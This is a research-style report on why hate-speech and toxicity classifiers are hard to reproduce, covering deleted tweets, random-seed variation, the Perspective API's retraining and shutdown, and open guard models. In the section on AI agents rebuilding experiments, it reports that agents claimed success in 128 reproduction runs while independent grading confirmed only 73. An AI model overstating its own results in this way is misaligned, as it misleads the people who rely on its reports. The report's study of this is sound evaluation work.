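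Losing a small share of its posts can ruin a dataset if most of the lost posts belong to one class. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, almost all the racist tweets came from one account. If that account closes or Twitter suspends it, almost the whole class disappears with it, and later scores for detecting racism will not be comparable with earlier ones.

Datasets shared as text don't lose posts that are later deleted. Davidson's dataset had apparently lost none, although Harris and colleagues write that all three of their datasets, including this one, came as identifiers and that many tweets were gone. They list 24,783 tweets for it, the same number that Brivio and Çöltekin found in the openly distributed copy.

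In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ended the free access that researchers had used for such downloads. A team now has to pay even to find out how many tweets in a list still exist or who wrote them. Arango and colleagues discovered the dominant accounts by looking up who wrote each tweet.

### What survives in a checkpoint

Once the original posts are gone, nobody can run the training code on them, but a checkpoint trained while they were online still works. If the dataset was released only as post identifiers, the checkpoint may be the only usable trace of the missing posts, though some people object on privacy grounds to keeping traces of deleted posts in model weights.

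Such a checkpoint can label new tweets roughly as the annotators would have and relabel the surviving ones, but it can't restore the original labels. After Arango and colleagues removed the leaks, both classifiers they examined disagreed with the annotators on many tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

A checkpoint alone is also a poor basis for auditing the labels. If it flags a harmless tweet in African American English, the annotators may have labelled many similar tweets as hateful, or they may have labelled them correctly and the network learned to react to swear words anyway. A reader with the training posts and labels could count the similar tweets and see how the annotators labelled them. The weights show only the combined result of the labels and the training, not who wrote the posts or how often the annotators disagreed.

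If the test posts are also gone, researchers can't check even the published score with the checkpoint alone. A file of per-item predictions and the annotators' labels would let them recompute the score without the texts, but they still couldn't judge whether the labels were right.

### AI agents that rebuild experiments

AI agents, language models that write and run programs with little supervision, can now do much of the work that Brivio and Çöltekin did by hand. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose one result in advance from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and had four agents try to reproduce it. They grouped the papers by what their authors had released. The best agent in each group reproduced the result for 41% of papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code.

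These groups contain different papers, and each agent tried each paper only once. For the strongest agent, the difference between the first and last groups is statistically clear, but the difference between the first two isn't. So the evidence that missing code hurts reproduction is stronger than the evidence that missing weights do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these rates probably understate what the best agents can do.

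When the code was missing, the agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. When only the weights were missing, they more often followed the method faithfully but still missed the published score. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, the random seed or the hardware caused those misses, because no human team repeated the experiments on the same machines. The agents' own verdicts were also unreliable. They claimed success in 128 runs, but the separate grading confirmed 73.

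Stronger agents can often replace missing code if the rest of the repository is intact. Faisal's *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (2026) describes a test in which Berkeley researchers deleted the central code from the repositories of 48 computer-science papers and asked agents to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 28 times. The new code is useful to someone who needs a working method, but it is not evidence of what the original authors ran. An agent that rewrote Agrawal and Awekar's program from their paper would probably miss the leak, just as a human team would.

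Fewer tests cover NLP experiments specifically. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) includes NLP in a set of 310 tasks that each require an agent to recreate a figure from a paper without seeing it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both fell well short of solving the whole set. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) covers social science but is closer to the work of Bose and colleagues, because its agents got the data and a description of the methods but no code. After rounding, more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors that the strongest agents produced matched the originals exactly, but reproducing whole papers accurately was much harder.

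Agents can also read code, which doesn't require the posts. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare 100 papers with their repositories. It found code for 87 papers, but could locate the code behind every result it traced for only eight of them. It also reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged only 1.7% incorrect. Such an audit could catch a program that copies tweets before splitting the dataset, even after every tweet has disappeared.

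In another audit, in July 2026, the company SAI ran agents on all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML, also a large machine-learning conference. One paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but its released checkpoint had 6.31% trained, according to 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026). The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in eight papers. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports this as eight out of 105 completed reproductions, whereas 程 counts the eight among 92 papers with at least five checkable claims.

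Low rates like these partly reflect the agents' own limits. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that independent teams got conflicting results on 242 of the 2,226 ICML papers covered by a public challenge. Some apparent refutations turned out to be wrong on review, and missing files left many other cases undecided.

For the hate-speech studies, agents would help most where the code is broken or a description is vague. An agent could repair Zhou and colleagues' program in several plausible ways and train each version. It could also build fifty swear-word dictionaries and report how much the effect varies between them, but it could not determine which dictionary Harris and colleagues used. If the weights are lost but the data survive, an agent could train a replacement classifier, though it would not be identical to the original.

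Lost material can make reproduction impossible. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers whose files they could not access, so their success rates don't cover them. SAI's audit included four papers that depended on models since taken offline, and nobody can rerun those experiments as published. An experiment on deleted tweets can't be rerun either, unless someone kept a copy.

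## Retraining experiments: the same code and data, different decisions

Retraining a harmful-content classifier with the original code and data usually gives about the same score, but some posts get different labels. In one experiment with 35 retrained toxicity classifiers, any two disagreed on about one text in twelve, and a third of all texts did not get the same label from all 35.

### How a random seed changes a classifier

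The seed often controls dropout as well as the order of the posts and the starting weights of the output layer. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Small early differences can grow because each update to the weights depends on the weights left by the previous one. A network with more than 100 million weights can fit a few thousand labelled posts about equally well in many ways. Classifiers trained with different seeds mostly agree on clear cases but draw the line between hateful and harmless posts in slightly different places. A post may score 0.52 with one seed and 0.47 with another, which changes its label if the threshold is 0.5.

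Someone who retrains a classifier with the published code, data and seed may still get a different model. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Graphics cards (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add those parts can vary. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different trained model.

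### Equal accuracy, different labels

Suppose two classifiers each label 90% of 1,000 test posts correctly, so each mislabels 100. With only two possible labels, they disagree on a post exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The number of disagreements can range from zero, if they mislabel the same 100 posts, to 200 (20%), if their errors don't overlap. If their errors are independent, each classifier has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 chance of being the only one wrong on a given post, so they disagree on 18% of posts.

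If five classifiers are each right on 90% of posts and their errors are independent, all five are right on 0.9⁵ = 59.05% of posts and all five are wrong on 0.001%. The remaining 41% get conflicting labels, although any two classifiers disagree on only 18%. Adding classifiers can raise the share of posts with conflicting labels but never lower it, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing how many classifiers were used.

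The term predictive multiplicity comes from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), which studied simpler models that predict outcomes such as rearrest from tables of personal data. In one arrest dataset, 44% of people would have received the opposite prediction from at least one competing model.

Real classifiers share many of their errors because some posts are hard for all of them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that multiplicity can be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, since it depends on how much the models' predictions overlap. The 18% and 41% are useful for comparison, but measuring how often actual classifiers disagree requires retraining them.

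### Forty retrained toxicity classifiers

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured this for two toxicity classifiers. They first tested eight English-capable models, each with more than 3,000 downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and chose the two best, both versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

To recreate the best one, they fine-tuned the same starting model 40 times on 4,601 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about social groups, changing only the random seed. They then dropped five models whose training error was too far above that of the published one. Test accuracy across the retrained models ranged from 83.4% to 86.8%, averaging 85.0%. The published model reached 83.4%, so the reproduction would have looked successful on accuracy alone.

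For the second classifier, they trained 20 models on 100,000 online comments from Jigsaw and kept 16. Test accuracy averaged 94.1%, with a minimum of 92.8%. They report a maximum of 100%, which is implausible for comments with noisy human labels and may be a mistake.

Both groups of models were run on ToxiGen and three other datasets. DynaHate contains texts that people wrote to fool a classifier, Social Bias Frames contains mostly implicit toxicity, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab.

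| Test texts | 35 ToxiGen models: any conflict | 35 ToxiGen models: average pair disagrees | 16 Jigsaw models: any conflict | 16 Jigsaw models: average pair disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 34.4% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

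Gomez and colleagues summarise this as roughly 30% of texts having a label that depends on the seed. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% is due only to the larger number of ToxiGen models. The pairwise figures, 8.3% and 6.9%, are easier to compare, and they are also what someone should expect from retraining a classifier once.

Most of these texts were unlike the training data. The published ToxiGen model classified only 58% of DynaHate texts correctly, while a program that flags nothing would get about 56% right. Classifiers this close to guessing will often disagree. The fairest figures are probably those for ToxiGen models on ToxiGen test texts, where 28.6% of texts had a conflict and an average pair of models disagreed on 6.8%. That is far below the 25.5% expected if models with 85% accuracy made errors independently.

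The rate of conflicting labels varied with the group a text targeted. The ToxiGen models gave conflicting labels to about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and about 30% of texts against women or men. The differences were larger for the Jigsaw models, which gave conflicting labels to racist texts more than twice as often as to texts against women or men. These figures pool four datasets, so the differences between groups may partly reflect which dataset supplied the texts about each group.

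Gomez and colleagues also tested whether the models disagreed only on texts that people disagree about. They used two more datasets with several annotators per text, and called a text clear if no annotator had dissented. The models disagreed more often on unclear texts, but also disagreed on many clear ones. The evidence from one dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, is weaker because some of its texts had only one annotator and so counted as clear automatically. In the other, WikiDetox, every comment had at least eight annotators. Taken together, the 40 ToxiGen models gave conflicting labels to 26.5% of all WikiDetox comments, clear and unclear. The 20 Jigsaw models did so for 4.7%, but WikiDetox was part of their training data.

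Gomez and colleagues compare the classifiers to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases, and argue that this arbitrariness violates freedom of expression, non-discrimination and fair procedure. The comparison overstates the randomness. If the models flipped fair coins on 34% of texts, an average pair would disagree on 17%, about twice the measured rate. When models disagreed on a text, they typically split about 86% to 14%. A deployed classifier also doesn't draw a new random number for each post, because the randomness came from training. Their argument still matters to someone whose post a platform removes, since an equally accurate classifier might have left it up. An auditor needs the checkpoint that made that decision to examine it.

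### How much average scores vary

Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, measured how random seeds affect macro F1. They took five BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze their weights, and trained output layers on each with three different seeds, which gave 15 classifiers per dataset.

| Dataset | Test posts | Lowest macro F1 | Highest macro F1 | Gap in points |
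|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | 860 | 0.647 | 0.731 | 8.4 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 2,701 | 0.675 | 0.731 | 5.6 |
| HateXplain | 5,024 | 0.630 | 0.680 | 5.0 |
| Davidson | 6,196 | 0.745 | 0.792 | 4.7 |
| DynaHate | 10,286 | 0.625 | 0.660 | 3.5 |
| Founta | 14,798 | 0.872 | 0.888 | 1.6 |
| ToxiGen | 62,738 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.4 |

The larger the test set, the smaller the gap, and the training sets grow in almost the same order. Masud and colleagues identify ToxiGen, which is machine-generated, as the only dataset unaffected by the seed, but its size could explain this just as well. They report significant differences between the best and worst classifiers on five of the seven datasets. That test is too lenient because they picked the two extremes after seeing all the scores. The gaps are still large enough to matter, since a paper could present a gain of eight points on OLID as a major advance.

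Other work finds steadier average scores. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026), a BERT classifier for implicit hate speech reached a mean macro F1 of 0.783 over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0025. Scores varied more when the researchers tested classifiers on a dataset other than the one used for training, with standard deviations of up to 0.0243, about ten times as high.

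Seeds also affect the results of safety tests on models that write text. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on harmless instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. All the fine-tuned models were still more harmful than the originals, so the finding that fine-tuning lowers safety did not depend on the seed.

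### What code and data cannot recover

These experiments suggest that a team with complete code and data can usually reproduce an average score, at least if it trains several times and the dataset is not too small. It can't reproduce every label the original model assigned, and many papers make claims that depend on those labels.

One example is error analysis, where authors often read a sample of misclassified posts and describe what went wrong. On ToxiGen's own test texts, the models retrained by Gomez and colleagues mislabelled about 15%, and any two of them disagreed on 6.8% on average. If two models are equally accurate, half of their disagreements, here 3.4% of all texts, are cases that the first gets wrong and the second gets right. A retrained model would therefore correctly label about 23% of the texts in the original error analysis (3.4 out of 15), and would make about as many new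 errors on other texts.

Other language tasks show the same pattern. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, average accuracy was 85% and barely changed with the seed, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On a task about word meanings, average accuracy was 68% and two runs gave different answers to 21% of the items. They also single out MRPC, a paraphrase task, as having stable accuracy but unstable answers, and report that two runs were both right on only 52% of items. The 52% figure can't be correct, because two runs with 90% accuracy must both be right on at least 80% of items.

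Measured bias can vary more across random seeds than accuracy does. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) measures bias with the equalized-odds gap. This compares posts that mention a topic, such as religion, with posts that don't, and takes the larger of two differences, one in the share of toxic posts the classifier catches and the other in the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. For one large model on HateXplain, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless posts) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while the gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Using the same code and data, one team could report a moderate bias and another a bias nearly three times as large. On the much larger Jigsaw dataset, the gap varied by at most about 0.05. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes earlier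 studies in which fairness also changed substantially with the seed, and one in which it changed with how researchers split the data.

Two classifiers can also give the same label for different reasons. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models per task, kept equally accurate ones, and estimated how much each word contributed to the label in texts that all the models labelled alike. The estimates still varied with the random seed, and more so for telling news from opinion than for sorting scientific abstracts by field. They did not test hate speech, but it probably resembles the news task more, because single words rarely determine the label. A claim that a classifier reacts to a particular word may therefore be true only of the checkpoint examined.

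An outsider can check the error sample and recompute the bias gap on the original test set using only saved per-item predictions. They need the weights to see how the same classifier would label a new or altered post, as in the test by Harris and colleagues, who replaced swear words in tweets and classified the tweets again.

### Whether a result from one checkpoint is worth reproducing

A sceptic could reply that a finding that disappears with another seed was never worth reproducing, and for claims about methods this is largely right. If researchers claim that a new training method improves hate-speech detection, the improvement should persist after retraining, and a checkpoint that happens to score well is poor evidence for it.

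Some findings hold up when the models are retrained. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compares a classifier of cyberbullying severity, trained on the spread of annotators' labels, with a matching classifier trained without that information. The researchers trained both with five seeds on each of ten data splits. The first classifier had a higher macro F1 with every seed, by 1.7 points on average, so nobody needs a particular checkpoint to confirm the advantage. Its lead on the most severe comments was less reliable. Before an adjustment to its scores, its F1 on those comments was 0.675 against 0.663, but it led in only four of the ten splits.

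The objection fails when the claim is about a particular classifier. A platform deploys one checkpoint, and a social scientist who labels a million posts normally uses one too. Their results depend on that checkpoint's quirks, even if another seed would have produced different ones. Without the checkpoint, outsiders also can't easily tell a lucky seed from a mistake. Brivio and Çöltekin faced this problem when the sentiment-based classifier lost its published lead.

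Authors should report results from several seeds and release the checkpoint they analysed. This is practical for most harmful-content classifiers. Gomez and colleagues needed an average of 80 minutes on one GPU to train a ToxiGen model, so five seeds would take less than seven hours. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* that repeated training can be impractical for much larger systems and doesn't capture the effect of other choices, such as which data to collect.

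Hate-speech researchers have reported variation between runs since at least *Learning from the Worst* (2020), which gives standard deviations over five training runs. Many NLP papers do not report this variation. Zhou and colleagues cite Steven Bethard's review of 85 papers, in which he found potentially risky uses of random seeds in more than half and a single fixed seed in 24.

Authors who release one of several checkpoints should state how they chose it. If they pick the best without saying so, its score will overstate what the method usually achieves, by several points on a small dataset like OLID. They can also publish the predictions of every run, which adds only one column per seed to a text file. Readers could then see, without training anything, which labels depend on the seed. A single checkpoint can't show this, so weights are useful alongside code and data but can't replace them.

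### What can still vary with the checkpoint in hand

The decision threshold can make the largest difference. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) measures how strongly a toxicity flag on a comment is associated with a flag on the reply. With one released classifier, the estimate was 1.16 at the default threshold and 1.35 when the researchers set the threshold so that the share of comments flagged matched the share humans had labelled toxic. With another classifier, it was 1.12 at both thresholds.

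The order of the labels can also cause errors. A classifier outputs one number per class, and a settings file records which number belongs to which label. If this file is missing, a user may swap two labels. With only two classes, the mistake is easy to notice because a classifier with 90% accuracy appears to have 10%. With three or more, swapping "hateful" and "offensive" may look like ordinary poor performance.

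The network must receive text in the same form as during training. A different tokenizer may split words differently or convert capitals to lower case. The text must also be prepared in the same way before tokenization. Masud and colleagues remove emojis and punctuation and replace links and usernames with placeholders, so running one of their classifiers on raw tweets would test it on unfamiliar input.

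Software and hardware usually have smaller effects. *Mojo* (2026) warns that upgrading cuDNN, a library for neural networks on GPUs, can silently change how the computer calculates a layer, even if the user's code stays the same. *TOPLOC* (2025) also names the GPU model and small differences in how programmers implement a layer as causes of variation. In text generation, though, the effects can be large. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, with 16-bit arithmetic, the answer text differed between at least one pair of GPU types for a median of about 85% of problems.

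A classifier should be much less sensitive to tiny rounding differences than a text generator. A generator chooses words in sequence, so one changed word can alter everything after it. A classifier computes one set of scores per post, and a rounding difference changes the label only if a score is very close to the threshold. Users can tell harmless rounding from a real fault by comparing their scores with the authors' saved scores. Differences in the sixth decimal place are probably due to hardware, while differences of several hundredths across many posts suggest a wrong tokenizer, setting or model version.

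## Toxicity classifiers as measuring tools: closed services and open weights

Many researchers use harmful-content classifiers as measuring tools, for example to test whether political debate has become ruder or to estimate how often a language model's answers are harmful. Anyone who wants to check such a finding needs the same classifier. For most of the past decade, the usual choice was Perspective API, a service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw runs on its own servers and will shut down on 31 December 2026. Alternatives include classifiers whose weights anyone can download.

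### How a comment filter came to grade language models

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers moderate readers' comments. A user sends a short text over the internet and receives scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and five related attributes, such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service is free, covers 18 languages and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw has never released the model's weights.

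Language models brought a second use. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that developers had begun using a tool made for human conversations to keep generative models from producing toxic text. Researchers also used it to compare models, often with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from 2020. Its makers selected about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut every sentence in two. A language model receives the first part as a prompt and writes 25 continuations, and Perspective scores each one. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, use three summary figures:

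- the toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score above 0.5;
- the toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5;
- the expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over the prompts.

Researchers usually report these figures separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Perspective's scores also determine which prompts count as toxic, so the results depend on Perspective twice.

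Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for papers that used or studied Perspective and sorted 241 of them by purpose.

| Role of Perspective in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

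Of these papers, 140 (58%) used Perspective as a tool rather than studying it. The counts are approximate. One author assigned all the categories, and a language model used as a check assigned the same category to 80% of the papers. The search also missed 12 papers, which were found by following citations.

Hartmann and colleagues object most strongly to using Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the finished model. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless posts in African American English, filtering removes those posts from the training data, and the evaluation can't reveal the loss because it relies on the same faulty classifier. The argument is plausible, but Hartmann and colleagues support it with examples from the literature and do not measure the size of the effect.

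### What changed when Jigsaw retrained the model

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without giving the versions public identifiers or letting users call an older one. It announced some updates in an online group but warned there that it could not announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effects of the retraining by sending old texts to the service again.

RealToxicityPrompts scored its sentences before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it. Pozzobon and colleagues report the drop as 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the two counts give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

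Many of the changes look like corrections. Prompts that lost the toxic label often contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex". Some of the largest drops in score were for texts with non-American names or technical terms such as "Bitcoin", and some of the largest rises were for texts with slurs. The newer version was probably better, but its scores were no longer comparable with the old ones.

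The retraining also affected HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM scored each model's outputs only once, when it added the model, so its ranking of 37 models mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023. The toxic fraction changed for only 13 models, but there were 24 changes of rank, since a model's rank can change when other models' scores do. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Its text-davinci-002 dropped three places even though its toxic fraction stayed at 0.101.

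Only three models moved more than three places in the ranking, and the least toxic ones, mainly from the authors' employer, Cohere, stayed near the top. The reordering would not have changed which models a reader considered among the safest, but it could easily have changed a reader's choice between two models in the lower half.

The problem was more serious for papers on making language models less toxic. One such method, UDDIA, had appeared only a few months before the rescoring, yet its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same outputs. The UDDIA team had copied the scores of rival methods from a 2021 paper, so the comparison used at least two versions of the classifier. With all outputs rescored together, UDDIA looked worse relative to its rivals than it had in the original paper.

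Researchers make a less visible error when they score new continuations but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts. The later version of Perspective rates nearly half of the prompts in the "toxic" group as harmless, and harmless prompts tend to draw milder continuations. The models then look safer than they would if one version had scored both prompts and continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found this pattern in five older language models.

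Jigsaw could have avoided most of this without releasing anything if it had numbered its versions and kept the old ones running. Version pinning solves the retraining problem for as long as the company maintains the service.

### Biases that outsiders could measure but not trace

Perspective's scores also differ between languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective rates German text as much more toxic than text in other languages. On average, a moderator relying on its scores would act against four times as many tweets and users when it scores the German text as when it scores an English translation. Hartmann and colleagues cite another study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

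Anyone with access to the service could find such gaps by sending it texts. Nobody outside Jigsaw could determine their cause, because the company did not document who had labelled the training data or where all of it came from. With the weights, researchers could have tested altered sentences without limit, even after the shutdown. They would also have needed the German training texts and the annotators' instructions to find the cause of the German gap.

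Jigsaw was still more open than most companies with a similar product. Its research pages list public datasets, papers, open-source code and a competition built on about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. It also published its finding that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness partly explains why Perspective's failures are so well documented, and that closed competitors may be no better.

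Some of Perspective's limits were undocumented. It scored only the first 501 characters of each text, according to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite. That is enough for most reader comments, but a language model's answer can be several times as long, and toxic language after that point would not affect the score.

### The shutdown and an archive of 5.9 million scores

Jigsaw is closing Perspective because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool. It will not offer direct help with migration. After 31 December, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat a measurement made with Perspective.

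Hartmann and colleagues tried to preserve a partial record of Perspective's scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they sent the service about 6.2 million texts from 77 public datasets and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most failures were in languages it does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text, the archive contains an identifier, the six scores, the language and the time of the query. It omits the texts because some of the datasets have restricted access or consist only of post identifiers.

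The archive is useful for several purposes:

- Developers of a new classifier can compare its scores with Perspective's on the same texts.
- Researchers can add a third measurement, from 2026, to the 2020 and 2023 scores for RealToxicityPrompts.
- With nearly two million scored comments from Civil Comments, whose texts are public, someone could train an open classifier to imitate Perspective. It would probably copy many of Perspective's errors as well, and it would still disagree with the original on some texts, as retrained classifiers generally do.

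It can't score a new text, which rules out the most common kind of language-model evaluation. A model released in 2027 will generate continuations that Perspective has never scored, so nobody will be able to add it to RealToxicityPrompts or HELM using the original scoring method. Experiments that change a word in a post and compare the scores will also be impossible.

The archive doesn't restore older versions either. A sociologist who reported rising toxicity in 2021 used a model that Jigsaw may have replaced several times since. If rescoring the same posts in 2026 shows no rise, the original analysis may have been wrong or the classifier may have changed. For datasets shared only as post identifiers, readers also have to find the texts again, and many posts have disappeared.

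Even the archive's scores may come from more than one version of the model. Hartmann and colleagues collected them over more than three months and recorded the time of each query, because Jigsaw publishes no version number. They scored two German-language datasets, of about 11,000 and 2,000 texts, twice because each has two separate public copies. This may allow a partial check, since matching scores from different days would suggest that the model stayed the same between those days.

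Hartmann and colleagues asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions. They also suggested that Jigsaw fund a successor or hand the project to a group able to maintain it, as Meta did when it transferred its evaluation platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Jigsaw appears not to have answered publicly by early December 2026. Its shutdown announcement predates the request and does not mention releasing the models. Jigsaw may worry about misuse of the weights, but that would not explain keeping the annotation guidelines private.

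### What comes with an open safety classifier

The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, from the company Unitary. Discourse, which makes forum software, built it into its product and describes it as trained models and code for all three of Jigsaw's toxic-comment competitions. The competition data are also public, so outsiders can run the models, read the training code and inspect the labels. Detoxify covers seven languages, but Unitary warns that it rates profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Discourse found Detoxify too strict for its more relaxed communities and planned to drop it.

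Newer tools are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge prompts and answers. The user typically supplies a text and a written policy listing what counts as unsafe, and the guard model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the first Llama Guard, which Meta built from its seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the two classifiers that came with HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. These classifiers judge whether a model's response does what the request asks. HarmBench's makers released the weights of both the main classifier and a smaller one, along with the requests and the evaluation code.

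Later guard models differ mainly in how much of the training data their makers published.

| Guard model | Policy | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 hazard categories | Not public |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Four harm categories | Not public |
| PolyGuard | Safety categories, 17 languages | Public, 1.91 million examples |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (Nvidia) | 12 core and nine finer categories | Public |
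| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Printed in full in the technical report | Described but not public, 1.19 million examples |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Written by the user | Not public |

The weights of all six are public. The category counts for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma come from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), and the details of PolyGuard and Nemotron come from *Opir* (2026). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also comes with a public test set of hand-labelled reasoning-model outputs. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) combines a guard model, the software to run it as a service, and 97,000 examples from existing safety datasets translated into Chinese.

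The policy text given to a guard model is part of the measuring tool. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents another open guard model, compares it with gpt-oss-safeguard. The latter needs a policy, so the paper uses the annotation standards from YuFeng-XGuard's own training data. This was a reasonable choice, but with a different policy gpt-oss-safeguard would have measured something different under the same name. To repeat such a test, an outsider needs the exact policy as well as the weights.

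### How far results depend on the judge

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open guard models on the same texts. Their F1 scores for detecting unsafe content in prompts ranged from 40% to 91%.

| Guard model | F1 on prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1, 7B | 39.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 48.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73.1 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5 |
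| ShieldGemma, 9B | 60.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88.4 |
| PolyGuard, 8B | 91.2 |

The F1 scores of the five Llama Guard models span 33 points, and the newest model is not the best. A paper that names "Llama Guard" as its judge without saying which model therefore omits information that could change its result. About 57% of the prompts are unsafe, so a program that flags every prompt would get an F1 of roughly 73%, as good as the best Llama Guard model.

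These scores partly measure agreement about definitions. Three large language models labelled the TRACE texts by majority vote, and people intervened only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its label. TRACE has nine risk categories and ShieldGemma has four, so ShieldGemma may lose points for not flagging content outside its policy.

Qwen3Guard's results depend on how "unsafe" is defined, even within a single checkpoint. The model has a third label, "controversial", for texts that some policies would allow. Users count these texts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

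| English prompt benchmark | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict (F1, %) | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average over all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Switching modes changes F1 by 12 to 15 points on these three benchmarks, but the direction varies because their annotators set different thresholds for what counts as harmful. *OpenGuardrails* also says that the inconsistent labelling criteria of ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation make evaluations unreliable.

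The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a headline average of 90.0 for the 8B model, calculated by taking the better mode's score on each benchmark. That is three points above PolyGuard, which averages 87.0 on the same seven benchmarks with no such choice. If Qwen3Guard's developers had to keep to a single mode instead of choosing after seeing the scores, it would trail PolyGuard by almost one point. Readers can work this out only because the report gives both sets of scores.

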